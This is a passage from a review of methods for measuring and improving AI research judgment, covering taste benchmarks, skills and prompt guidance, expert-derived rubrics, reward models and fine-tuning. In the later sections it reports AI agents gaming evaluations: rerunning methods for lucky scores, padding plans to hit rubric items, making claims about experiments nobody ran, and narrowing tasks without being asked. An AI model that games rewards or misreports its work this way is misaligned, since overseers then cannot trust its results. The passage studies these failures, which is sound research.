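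If ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 would mean that two judges rank a random pair of arguments in the same order about 82% of the time. TASTE researchers agreed 53% of the time before any filtering. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and the argument dataset contains many obviously bad critiques, which are easy to agree on. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that developers should ask experts about specific claims or objections where possible. The biomedical experts who assessed papers step by step also agreed most when the question was about something in front of them.

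In early tests, models that were better in general were also better at rating arguments, which was not true on TASTE. Extra reasoning did not usually help. But Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well just by recognising who wrote each critique. About half of the critiques in the first version came from models, and those were mostly weak, while the long critiques written by the team were almost always strong. Comparing critiques by the same kind of author would be a fairer test.

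### Tests that need no expert labels

Some tests take their answers from events instead of opinions. The easiest to build use citation counts. For *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) collected 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024 and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by average monthly citations over the first 15 months. A model then read short descriptions of the methods in pairs and chose one from each pair. Its score was the correlation between the citation ranking and the ranking produced by its choices.

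When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introduction and methods of each paper, it scored 0.525. These sections often discuss results, so the model had information that nobody has when choosing a project. Mahajan and colleagues therefore treated 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. They were confident that the models of the time fell short of it, but were reluctant to say that those models were worse than people.

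That caution was sensible. With 38 papers, a correlation of 0.525 could easily have come out anywhere between 0.25 and 0.7. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the test covers only ranking successful papers, not judging whether an idea was worth trying. Papers also get cited because they have famous authors or offer convenient tools, not only because their ideas are good.

*IdeaTaste*, by Zhong and colleagues, compares AI proposals with what researchers go on to publish. This method avoids the wait for citations but partly rewards conformity.

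Another option is to give a model the central claim of a published paper without the experiments and see whether it proposes them. In a discussion of the forum post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a commenter, djr, described building a benchmark focused on follow-up experiments that more or less have to be run to test a core claim. This is a good restriction because researchers can reasonably disagree about optional experiments. A model may also remember the paper, so djr checked by giving it only the title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible. The guesses of a model trained before the paper came out can show how much can be inferred from the title alone. Even with these checks, the reference answers include only the experiments that the researchers chose to publish.

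The most direct test is to let a model choose experiments and see how well they work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, which keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of real time.

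Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a model needs to match an expert. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The study used 24 human experts, with at least two on each task, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

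So at least one model is probably better than good researchers at choosing experiments when the problem is fixed and a score shows what works. The size of its lead depends on the measure, though. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way.

Opus 5.5's result is compatible with the low scores on TASTE, where models had to judge whole projects without trying anything. Models may be worse at this kind of judgment, or ten-minute opinions from a few researchers may be too noisy to measure how good they are. More opinions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A developer could learn more by asking the same experts to predict the results of small experiments, running those experiments, and giving more weight to the opinions of those who predicted well.

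## Expert judgment as prompts and written guidance

The easiest way to try to improve an agent's judgment is to write down what experts know and put it in the agent's prompt. This doesn't require training the model, and the developer can quickly undo it. How well it works depends a lot on how the guidance is written.

### Forms of guidance

The table shows five ways to write down one judgment, the supervisor's suspicion that his student had not tuned her baseline.

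| Form | What the agent reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | "Be sceptical of large gains." | Doesn't say which gains to doubt |
| Conditional rule | "If the baseline scores well below what other groups get from the same model and data, retune it before planning more experiments." | Covers only the situation it names |
| Rubric | "Score 1 for an untuned baseline, 3 for equal tuning, 5 for a baseline that also matches published results." | Grades a result without saying what to do next |
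| Worked example | The student's plot, the 61%, the remembered 70%, and the decision to spend an afternoon retuning | Leaves the agent to work out which details matter |
| Instruction file | Any of the above, perhaps with a script that looks up published scores | The agent has to open it at the right moment |

Instruction files, often called skills, are the newest of these. An agent opens one only when a task seems to need it, so a laboratory can keep many of them without filling up the prompt. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised the average success rate from 34% to 51%. The gain was largest in natural science, where the rate rose from 42% to 71%, and much smaller in software engineering, probably because models' training data already includes plenty of good programming advice. Short,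 focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

These gains are probably larger than a typical skill would produce, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. A program also had to be able to check every answer, so the results are better evidence about following a specialist procedure than about deciding whether to believe a finding.

In three of the combinations, agents that wrote their own skills before attempting the task had success rates 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of these skills contained errors stated as fact, and the agents never opened others.

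Software that repeatedly improves a skill does better. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that automatically optimised skills reached 61% on 83 of these tasks, compared with 56% for human-written ones. Human-written skills were ahead in science, by 67% to 57%, but there were only 14 science tasks, so the gap amounts to between one and two tasks. Rewriting skills without testing them is riskier. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) followed expert-written skills through 30 rounds of revision by agents and linked a decline in performance to the loss of specific content from the originals. A developer who lets agents edit an expert's rules should keep the original and check that the edited version keeps the rules' conditions.

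### Teachers' decisions in a prompt

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually complete test of decisions elicited from experts. It used online maths tutoring chats in which children in the first to fifth grades made a mistake and an inexperienced tutor replied. The method, called Bridge, used cognitive task analysis with four maths teachers, each with at least six years' experience.

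Two of the teachers rewrote the tutors' replies and met one of the researchers every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. These discussions produced a three-step framework, which the other two teachers then tried out. The teacher first decides what kind of error the student made, such as a guess or a careless slip. She then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and finally an intention, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student. Each step has a list of 7 to 11 options. Teachers used the framework to record their decisions for 700 conversations and wrote a better reply for each.

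Wang and colleagues then had three language models reply to conversations from the dataset. Each model replied without any decisions, with a teacher's decisions, with decisions it chose itself from the same lists, and with random decisions. Other teachers compared each reply with the original tutor's, without knowing who or what had written either. They rated from −2 to 2 which reply was more useful, more caring and more human-sounding, and which they would rather send. The table shows the averages.

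| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| A teacher's | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The model's own | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Replies written by the teachers themselves scored 1.02.

In one conversation, a student answered that 15 − 6 is 11. When GPT-4 was given no decisions, it congratulated the student on getting it right. When it was given a teacher's decisions, it split 15 into 10 and 5 and worked through the subtraction. When it used its own decisions, it asked whether the student was sure and suggested trying again.

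Following the three steps was not enough by itself. When the decisions were random, GPT-4 did worse than with no steps at all, because the decisions did not fit the student. But it did just as well with its own decisions as with the teachers'. For GPT-4, the valuable part of the teachers' contribution therefore seems to have been the questions to ask and the possible answers, since the model could judge the particular case itself. GPT-3.5 could not, as it did worse with its own decisions than with none and mostly chose to correct the mistake directly.

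The agents that wrote their own skills may have performed so poorly because they had to invent the whole procedure, whereas GPT-4 only had to answer an expert's questions about one case.

Raters judged only 40 replies for each model and condition, so small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues write that teachers' decisions significantly improved the overall scores of all three models, but their averages show Llama 2 doing slightly worse. They also did not test a framework from someone who had never taught, so some of GPT-4's gain may have come just from thinking before replying.

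### Stated and inferred rules

A teacher explaining her method in an interview may leave out things she does without thinking. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, reused the Bridge data to test whether a model could recover what teachers leave out from their replies. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with the inexperienced tutor's reply and the teacher's better one, and asked it to extract the teachers' thinking as a series of steps.

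GPT-4o then used these steps to reply to 122 other conversations. It also graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. The table shows how much each kind of guidance raised the average grade compared with no guidance.

| Guidance | Gain |
|---|---|
| The three-step framework from the teacher interviews | 0.47 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.43 |
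| Steps inferred from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 |
| Steps inferred from conversations, with no limit | 0.72 |

The unrestricted inferred steps beat the teachers' framework by 0.246 points, a statistically significant but small difference on a 10-point scale. Perhaps more surprisingly, the second row shows that GPT-4o, using only general knowledge, wrote guidance about as helpful as what Wang and colleagues got from months of meetings with teachers. Its training data ended shortly before their paper appeared, so it was not copying them. Elementary maths teaching is very well documented, though, unlike a small research specialty.

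Cho and colleagues also gave the guidance to people who had never tutored maths, about 90 per group. Those who read the unrestricted inferred steps came 0.517 points closer to the teachers' scores than those who read the teachers' own framework.

However, most of the advantage was in tone. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the inferred steps raised caring by 0.45 points more than the teachers' framework did, but the difference in usefulness was 0.17 and not statistically significant. Among the human beginners, the difference was 0.82 for caring and again not significant for usefulness. The inferred steps had the tutor begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement, which was one option among many in the teachers' framework. About 60% of the replies that beginners wrote with the inferred steps opened with a phrase like "Great job".

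That suggests the comparison was partly between two forms of guidance. Wang and colleagues had designed a menu for recording decisions, while GPT-4o wrote a list of instructions. When Cho and colleagues limited the inferred guidance to three steps, it no longer did significantly better than the teachers' framework. Rewriting the teachers' menu as plain instructions might have removed much of the difference.

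The grading is another weak point, because GPT-4o inferred the steps, wrote the replies and then graded them. A different company's model gave similar grades, and two newer Claude models produced mostly similar results when they did the whole procedure. Eight experienced human tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The grades are therefore less reliable for usefulness, which is the quality that matters most for research.

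Some evidence suggests that the inferred steps contained real knowledge about teaching maths. General tutoring tips from two university websites raised the overall grade about as much as the inferred steps did, but replies written with the tips scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The method also needs a capable model. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' framework produced better replies than the inferred steps did.

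### From tutoring to research

Of the tutoring results, those on usefulness are the closest to research judgment, because a kinder tone alone can improve a tutor's reply but not a recommendation to run the wrong experiment. On usefulness, inferring rules from behaviour had no clear advantage over asking the experts. Wang and colleagues warn that their framework may not transfer even to other school subjects.

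Research decisions also take much more context to understand. A few lines of chat are usually enough to understand a child's mistake, whereas the supervisor's remark makes sense only to someone who knows what results other groups get from the same model. The closest equivalent to the Bridge data would be several hundred student plans, each with a supervisor's correction and the facts the supervisor relied on. Laboratories produce such corrections every week but rarely keep them. Cho and colleagues found that guidance inferred from only one to three conversations was unreliable.

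Even with enough examples, each method would miss something. The researcher who advised her interviewer to always look at validation loss first had not done so herself, which a model could detect from the recording. But the researcher who abandoned her error detector said she would have continued if one remedy had raised the score to 68%. No remedy did, so no model could have inferred that condition from her behaviour.

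It therefore makes sense to use both. A model can infer a draft rule from the records, and the expert can then say when she would not follow it. The developer can test the inferred rule, the expert's own rule and the combined version on decisions the model was not given. This takes little more work than collecting one kind of rule, and would show which kind is worth collecting in that field.

### A reviewer's hunch as a checklist

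Experts can also try to turn their own hunches into instructions. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (Markhasin, 2025) describes a prompt of more than 30,000 characters in which Markhasin, a physical chemist, sets out his way of reviewing an experimental chemistry paper. The user pastes the prompt in once, and later requests such as "analyse the main result" trigger the relevant part.

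He developed the prompt on a paper he knew to be badly flawed. It reported a cheap way to enrich water in the rare isotope oxygen-17 by slow evaporation and distillation. His first reaction was that this was too good to be true, and when he asked himself why, he found several reasons. The result would have been very valuable, yet the methods were ordinary and the equipment partly improvised. Basic physical chemistry suggested that such a simple setup could not separate the isotopes well, and the paper included no calculation to show otherwise. He turned each reason into a check that a model could carry out.

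The prompt also requires the model to estimate what the equipment could achieve. The paper did not give the size of the distillation column, so the model has to estimate it from a photograph by comparing the column with a one-litre flask. With earlier versions of the prompt, models noted that the equipment looked inadequate but still concluded that the experiment had worked because the paper reported high enrichment. Markhasin therefore added an instruction to judge the method without using the results as evidence for it.

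With the finished prompt, several models concluded that the paper's main claim was doubtful. They also raised two problems the expert had missed: a poor choice of column packing and boiling points that did not make sense. This example shows that an expert can turn a hunch into a useful prompt by repeatedly asking why.

Markhasin's test does not show that the prompt reviews papers well, because he ran it only on the paper he had used to write it and did not score the results. He also deliberately made the prompt too critical, because he thought false alarms were easier to deal with than missed flaws. A prompt that condemned every paper would have done equally well on this test. Running both his prompt and a one-line request for a critical review on 20 sound papers and 20 flawed ones would show whether the other 30,000 characters improve the reviews.

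### Learning rules from 15 choices

Markhasin could explain his suspicion, but a scientist may know which of two proposals she prefers without being able to give a rule. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn rules from such choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, then another 10 pairs for which the system had to predict their choices. The system adjusted only written rubrics, rules and notes, and a small formula that combined the resulting scores, while the language model's weights stayed fixed.

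The model first scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. The system then predicts a choice between proposals A and B from

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,[s_k(A) - s_k(B)] + \sum_r \alpha_r\,[a_r(A) - a_r(B)]$$

Here s_k is a proposal's score on criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. In the second sum, a_r indicates whether conditional rule r applies to a proposal, and α_r is how much the rule counts. If U is positive, the system predicts that the researcher will prefer A.

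Suppose A scores 4 for novelty and 2 for generality, while B scores 2 and 5, and nothing else differs. A researcher who weights novelty at 2 and generality at 1 gets U = 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1 and prefers A. A colleague with the opposite weights gets U = 1 × 2 − 2 × 3 = −4 and prefers B. They agree on the scores but weight the two qualities differently, as many of the researchers in TASTE did.

Before seeing any of the seven researchers' choices, the system learns a shared rubric and shared weights from older proposals. In the process that gives the method its name, a "student" judges proposals from what was known at the time. A "teacher" who can see later evidence, such as citations and reviews, then looks for the causes of the student's mistakes and revises the student's instructions. For example, if the student gave high novelty scores to proposals that merely claimed to be novel, the teacher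 might require evidence of novelty from the literature. To prevent hindsight leakage, a screening step rejects revisions that reveal outcomes. The system keeps a revision only if it helps on held-out proposals.

A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two proposals swapped places, and pairs counted more when the researcher was more confident about them. The full system scored 69%. Putting the 15 comparisons directly into the prompt and summarising them in a profile of the researcher each scored 48%. Three methods in which agents built up a description of the researcher scored 42 to 52%, and three methods that trained a separate preference model for each researcher scored 60 to 64%.

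The gap between 69% and 48% overstates how much better the system captured the researchers' judgment. Swapping A and B in the formula only reverses the sign of U, so the system picks the same option in either order and would score about 50% by guessing. A prompted model that guessed separately for each order would score about 25%. The lead over the best trained method is also uncertain, because five percentage points amount to only three or four of the 70 test pairs.

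The system scored 68% with only the shared rubric, weights and rules, so all the adjustments for individual researchers together added about one pair. These adjustments helped a smaller model more, raising its score from 54% to 61% over the 15 comparisons. In TASTE, too, a rubric helped more consistently than examples of researchers' judgments. A developer with little expert time should probably spend it on a good shared rubric before trying to capture individual preferences.

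Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from several fields use the system to explore proposals. When its ranking differed from that of a model given each researcher's history in its prompt, the researcher engaged more with the system's choice in 68% of cases, excluding ties. This suggests that the system can help people find ideas they like, but it does not show that those ideas are better.

### Directions for automated researchers

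An expert can also guide an agent by telling it what to work on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), where agents worked on training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. They gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the data more weight. These agents improved faster and ended with better results than nine agents that chose their own directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas, but still closed almost three times as much of the performance gap as two human researchers did.

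Agents performed worse with more detailed instructions. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which an agent had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test and then train fully. The workflow led agents to start compute-heavy training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Without it, they designed small experiments to check the assumption first. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas also led to much worse results, but Claude had written that list, so this is not evidence against ideas from experts. Both findings come from development runs and are preliminary.

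The August study by Chen and colleagues tested experts' ideas directly. Its 28 participants each had at least a year's experience in AI safety research and had written a paper on one of the types of misbehaviour studied. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven types. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

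The comparison favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods for each type of misbehaviour and saw how each one scored, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. If a method damaged a model's general abilities, the agent could revise the method and try again. For three of the seven types, no human idea both scored above zero and left those abilities intact. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and humans refine them.

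A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more informative about guidance. It compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first set were told to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, so having a person choose the starting point made little difference. Both sets of agents could still draw on human knowledge, because all had read the same survey of published research.

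Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. They explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods they had converged as much as the other teams. This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting points helped a lot. But the August agents used a newer model, had a literature survey, and were given specific ideas rather than the vague directions used in April. Any of these could explain the difference, so it is too early to say that agents no longer benefit from a human's choice of direction.

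In both studies, the agents could measure their results with a score, which probably explains why expert ideas mattered so little. If an agent can train and test a method in half an hour, knowing which method to try first saves only a few hours. Wen and colleagues suggest that on such problems, trying many different ideas may make up for a lack of taste. That can't work when each attempt takes months or nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

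A measurable goal also moves the expert's judgment earlier, because someone has to choose the measure. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve their score on a single benchmark, the resulting method did not work more generally, so they used three to five benchmarks for each type of misbehaviour, plus one that the agents never saw. Even then, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

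Without such a measure, a few words about what to study can matter more. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that changing the one or two sentences that set an agent's research area changed the kind of research it produced. AI reviewers rated the resulting papers about good enough for a workshop but low in novelty. The prompts reproduced in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) set a scope and gave rules for checking results, and some included example directions that the agents were free to ignore. The agents decided what to prove and how. An expert could add a good deal to prompts like these.

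But good directions are not always enough. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents failed even with ideas from the original scientists, partly because they reduced the scope of the task without being asked to. Running for longer did not reliably produce better papers. These agents needed to know when to distrust a result and when to go back, and conditional rules from interviews and recordings are supposed to teach this. A developer could test whether they do by giving such rules to half of the agents and asking the original scientists to judge the papers without knowing which half had the rules.

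## Expert judgment as fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning might teach a model judgment that experts cannot put into rules, but no published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of scientists thinking aloud. The same seems true of interview transcripts, though that is less certain.

The work closest to fine-tuning on recordings of experts differs in purpose, scale or data. Wurgaft and colleagues used their transcripts to study how people reason, and Le's pilot covers only six sessions. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a speech model trained on about 5,000 hours of dialogue, but its developers prepared the think-aloud responses instead of recording experts. The evidence on fine-tuning therefore comes from maths solutions, citation counts, ratings and rubrics.

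### Imitating what an expert said

To train a model on transcripts, a developer splits each one into a prompt and a target. The prompt describes the situation, such as the plot, the run's settings and the earlier results. The target is what the expert then said and decided. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) in the target more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After a few passes through the data, the model should respond to new situations more as the expert would.

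Think-aloud recordings suit fine-tuning best because they keep the expert's observations and doubts in the order they occurred. Journals written during a project also work. Interviews are less suitable, since a model that imitates them learns to explain decisions after the fact.

An expert's words probably add something that a simpler dataset of only her choices would lack. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had language models search for psychological theories of how individual people choose between risky options. The theories predicted new choices significantly better when the search also used what people had said while choosing. However, the participants were not scientists, and the researchers did not fine-tune a model on their words.

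### What a thousand examples can do

Two studies in early 2025 found that very small datasets can improve a model a great deal. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They removed questions that two smaller models could already answer, then picked 1,000 across many topics, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 8 to 15 out of 30. The score reached 17 when the researchers also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

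Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from tens of millions of problems and kept 817, with carefully chosen solutions. Training on these raised the same base model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training it instead on 100,000 less carefully selected examples lowered the score to 6.5%. The starting score differs from the one in s1 because the two teams measured it differently.

These results are encouraging because a laboratory could collect 1,000 examples from its scientists. But both teams relied on problems with known answers. Muennighoff and colleagues used the answers to find questions that were hard enough, and Ye and colleagues used them to discard wrong solutions. A laboratory would have to wait years to filter decisions about research projects this way.

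Both teams also think the ability was already in the model and the examples only brought it out. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, whose earlier training had included less mathematics, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10%. Language models are trained on vast numbers of worked solutions, but papers rarely show a researcher doubting a baseline, so there may be less research judgment to bring out.

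Only 53.6% of the reasoning traces in the s1 dataset led to a correct answer. The model therefore probably learned to try something, check it and start again, more than it learned any particular mathematics. Checking helps in mathematics because it exposes mistakes. But the supervisor who distrusted his student's baseline also needed to know that other groups got 70%, which he could not have learned through careful checking.

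### Learning a score from experts' choices

A preference pair contains no reasoning to imitate, only a choice. A developer can use many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a proposal and gives it a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that an expert will prefer proposal A to proposal B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

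Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. From the difference of 1, the formula predicts that an expert will choose A 73% of the time. If she does, training moves the scores slightly further apart. If she chooses B, training moves them closer together by about 2.7 times as much, because the prediction was further off. These adjustments cancel out when 73 of every 100 experts prefer A. Disagreement among experts therefore narrows the gap between the scores, as it should. But one expert's judgment of a pair isn't enough to distinguish a close call from a mistake.

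The developer then freezes the reward model and uses it to train the agent by reinforcement learning. The agent writes several proposals for the same problem, the reward model scores them, and training makes the agent more likely to write proposals like those that scored above the group's average. No expert takes part in this stage, so a few thousand judgments can guide training on any number of new proposals.

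This method suits comparisons of proposals or critiques. It could also use plots that a scientist has sorted into those she believes and those she would check first, since each plot in one group forms a pair with each plot in the other.

### Citations as a substitute for experts

Expert choices are expensive, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts instead. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, drawing on 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would keep a pair with 20 and 10 citations but not one with 100 and 80. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

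They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles and abstracts of two papers, reason in writing and predict which paper had more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this version does not need the Bradley-Terry formula. In the tests below, an answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. The figures for these tests are from a 30-billion-parameter model.

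| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 citation pairs from all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 citation pairs from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics pairs, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| 611 pairs with different peer review scores at ICLR, an AI conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs with different amounts of online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
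| 160 citation pairs in biology | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The model clearly learned something that carries over to new papers and, more weakly, to new fields. It also improved at comparing papers linked to the same academic, so it was not just recognising the work of famous people. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, getting only 11 fewer pairs right than the trained model. Citation training seems to have brought a small model to about the level a large general model reaches without it.

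Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of Scientific Judge as the reward for training a model to propose follow-up ideas to recent papers. Three other language models picked the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. With an ordinary, untrained judge as the reward, the figure was still 73%, so much of the improvement did not depend on citations. No person judged the ideas or tried them out.

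Citations measure attention, which depends on fashion and convenience as well as quality. Tong and colleagues concede that citations are imperfect and miss papers whose importance emerges late. They count the result on online attention as evidence that the model's judgment generalises, but we would expect the same result if the model had learned what gets noticed. The peer review result is better evidence that the model can judge scientific quality, because reviewers score papers before most citations arrive. However, that test used only papers rated in the top and bottom tenth each year, which are the easiest to tell apart.

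Abstracts also usually report results, so Scientific Judge may be better at recognising a successful paper than at recognising a promising idea.

### TIGER and the taste of individual researchers

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on individual researchers' preferences. Five language models each proposed one idea for each of 400 real research requests submitted to Hypogenic AI. Two PhD researchers independently rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them, each serving as an artificial researcher with its own preferences.

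Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each rater on 320 of the requests. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry method that compares all five ideas for a request at once, and also trained each model to predict the ratings. The table shows how often each reward model, tested on the other 80 requests, correctly ordered two ideas that a PhD researcher had rated differently.

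| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Predicting researcher 1 | Predicting researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| The three language models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

One researcher's ratings predicted the other's fairly well, and much better than language models' ratings did. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both researchers, and personal taste added only two to five percentage points. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep. A developer with two experts might get better results by combining their ratings than by building a model of each. But the requests ranged from the humanities to the life sciences, so neither researcher can have been an expert on most of them, and specialists might differ more.

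In the last stage, Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write ideas. The two researchers each compared 30 ideas from their own model with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained model's idea 19 times and the other 17, for a combined 36 out of 60. Random choices would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time.

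This is weak evidence of an improvement over an old model. It doesn't show that personal training helped, because neither researcher compared ideas from their own model with ideas from the other researcher's model. The artificial researchers did make this comparison and always preferred their own model overall. Fan and colleagues' Privileged Hindsight Distillation also gained very little from individual preferences.

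### Rubrics as rewards

A reward model learned from choices doesn't show why one proposal scored higher than another. A rubric does, and it can also serve as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own list of criteria. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion j, which gives c_j = 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

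$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the student who wants to plan three weeks of follow-up experiments, a rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to retuning the baseline first, 0.7 to saying what result would end the project, and 0.3 to estimating the cost. A plan that does only the first and last scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. Reinforcement learning then uses this score as the reward, just as it would use a reward model's score. In the study, giving the whole rubric to the grading model and asking for one overall score worked better than adding up the weights.

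Interviews and critiques are the best sources for such rubrics, because an expert's answer to "What would change your mind?" or a flaw she considers decisive needs little rewriting to become a criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to answer medical questions, using about 3,500 conversations. They tested the trained models on another 1,000 conversations, using rubrics written by doctors.

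| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a grading model's overall impression | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst, so training only on transcripts may be a mistake. But the test also used rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics, and it covered medical questions rather than research tasks. Judging by the last two rows, an expert may not need to write the rubric herself if she can supply a good answer for a model to work from. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question. This did worse than rubrics written for each question.

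Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied the method to research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. The machine learning papers yielded 6,872 goals for training. The model being trained wrote plans without seeing the rubrics, and a frozen copy of the original model used the rubrics to grade them. Human experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubrics.

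This is the best evidence so far that rubrics can improve a model's research planning. However, rubrics extracted from papers omit whatever the papers omit, including checks that scientists make but don't report. Goel and colleagues also left judgments of novelty and value to the people who set the goals. A useful next experiment would add criteria from expert interviews to half of these rubrics and test whether experts prefer the resulting plans.

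### How training can go wrong

A model can pick up an expert's manner without the expert's competence. After training on a supervisor's remarks, it might output "check the baseline first" in the same confident tone with no reason to doubt the baseline. A developer can test for this by training a second copy of the model on the same transcripts with the decisions shuffled between situations. If the second copy does equally well on new cases, the first has learned only how the expert talks.

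Model-generated transcripts could make this problem worse. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's simulated think-alouds with recordings of ten students solving chemistry problems and found the simulations "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Ericsson and Simon would see these as signs of explaining instead of thinking aloud.

The transcript may also omit the decisive step. If the supervisor never mentions the 70%, the model learns to reach his conclusion without the fact behind it. Even if he says "we got 70 on that", the model has no memory of that result and may learn to make up numbers. An editor should therefore move remembered facts from the target into the prompt, so that the model learns to use them instead of inventing them.

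The biases of a few experts also do more damage in training than in a test, where they distort a score. An expert's dislike of synthetic data, for example, could affect every proposal the trained agent writes. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences often pick up annotators' biases, along with superficial features such as length and formatting. A developer can check for this by training the reward model without one expert's judgments and testing whether it predicts them.

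Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward. Goel and colleagues' model began writing much longer plans, because a long plan is more likely to mention everything in the rubric, and they had to penalise any plan over a fixed length. Gu and colleagues feared that their model would earn high scores with polished wording or claims about experiments nobody had run. They had another model rewrite each idea neutrally before scoring it, and they subtracted points for faults such as invented evidence and lack of novelty. When they trained a version without these deductions, one of the artificial researchers preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. The learned taste score was therefore not safe to use alone, at least for that rater.

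### Learning from agents' own research

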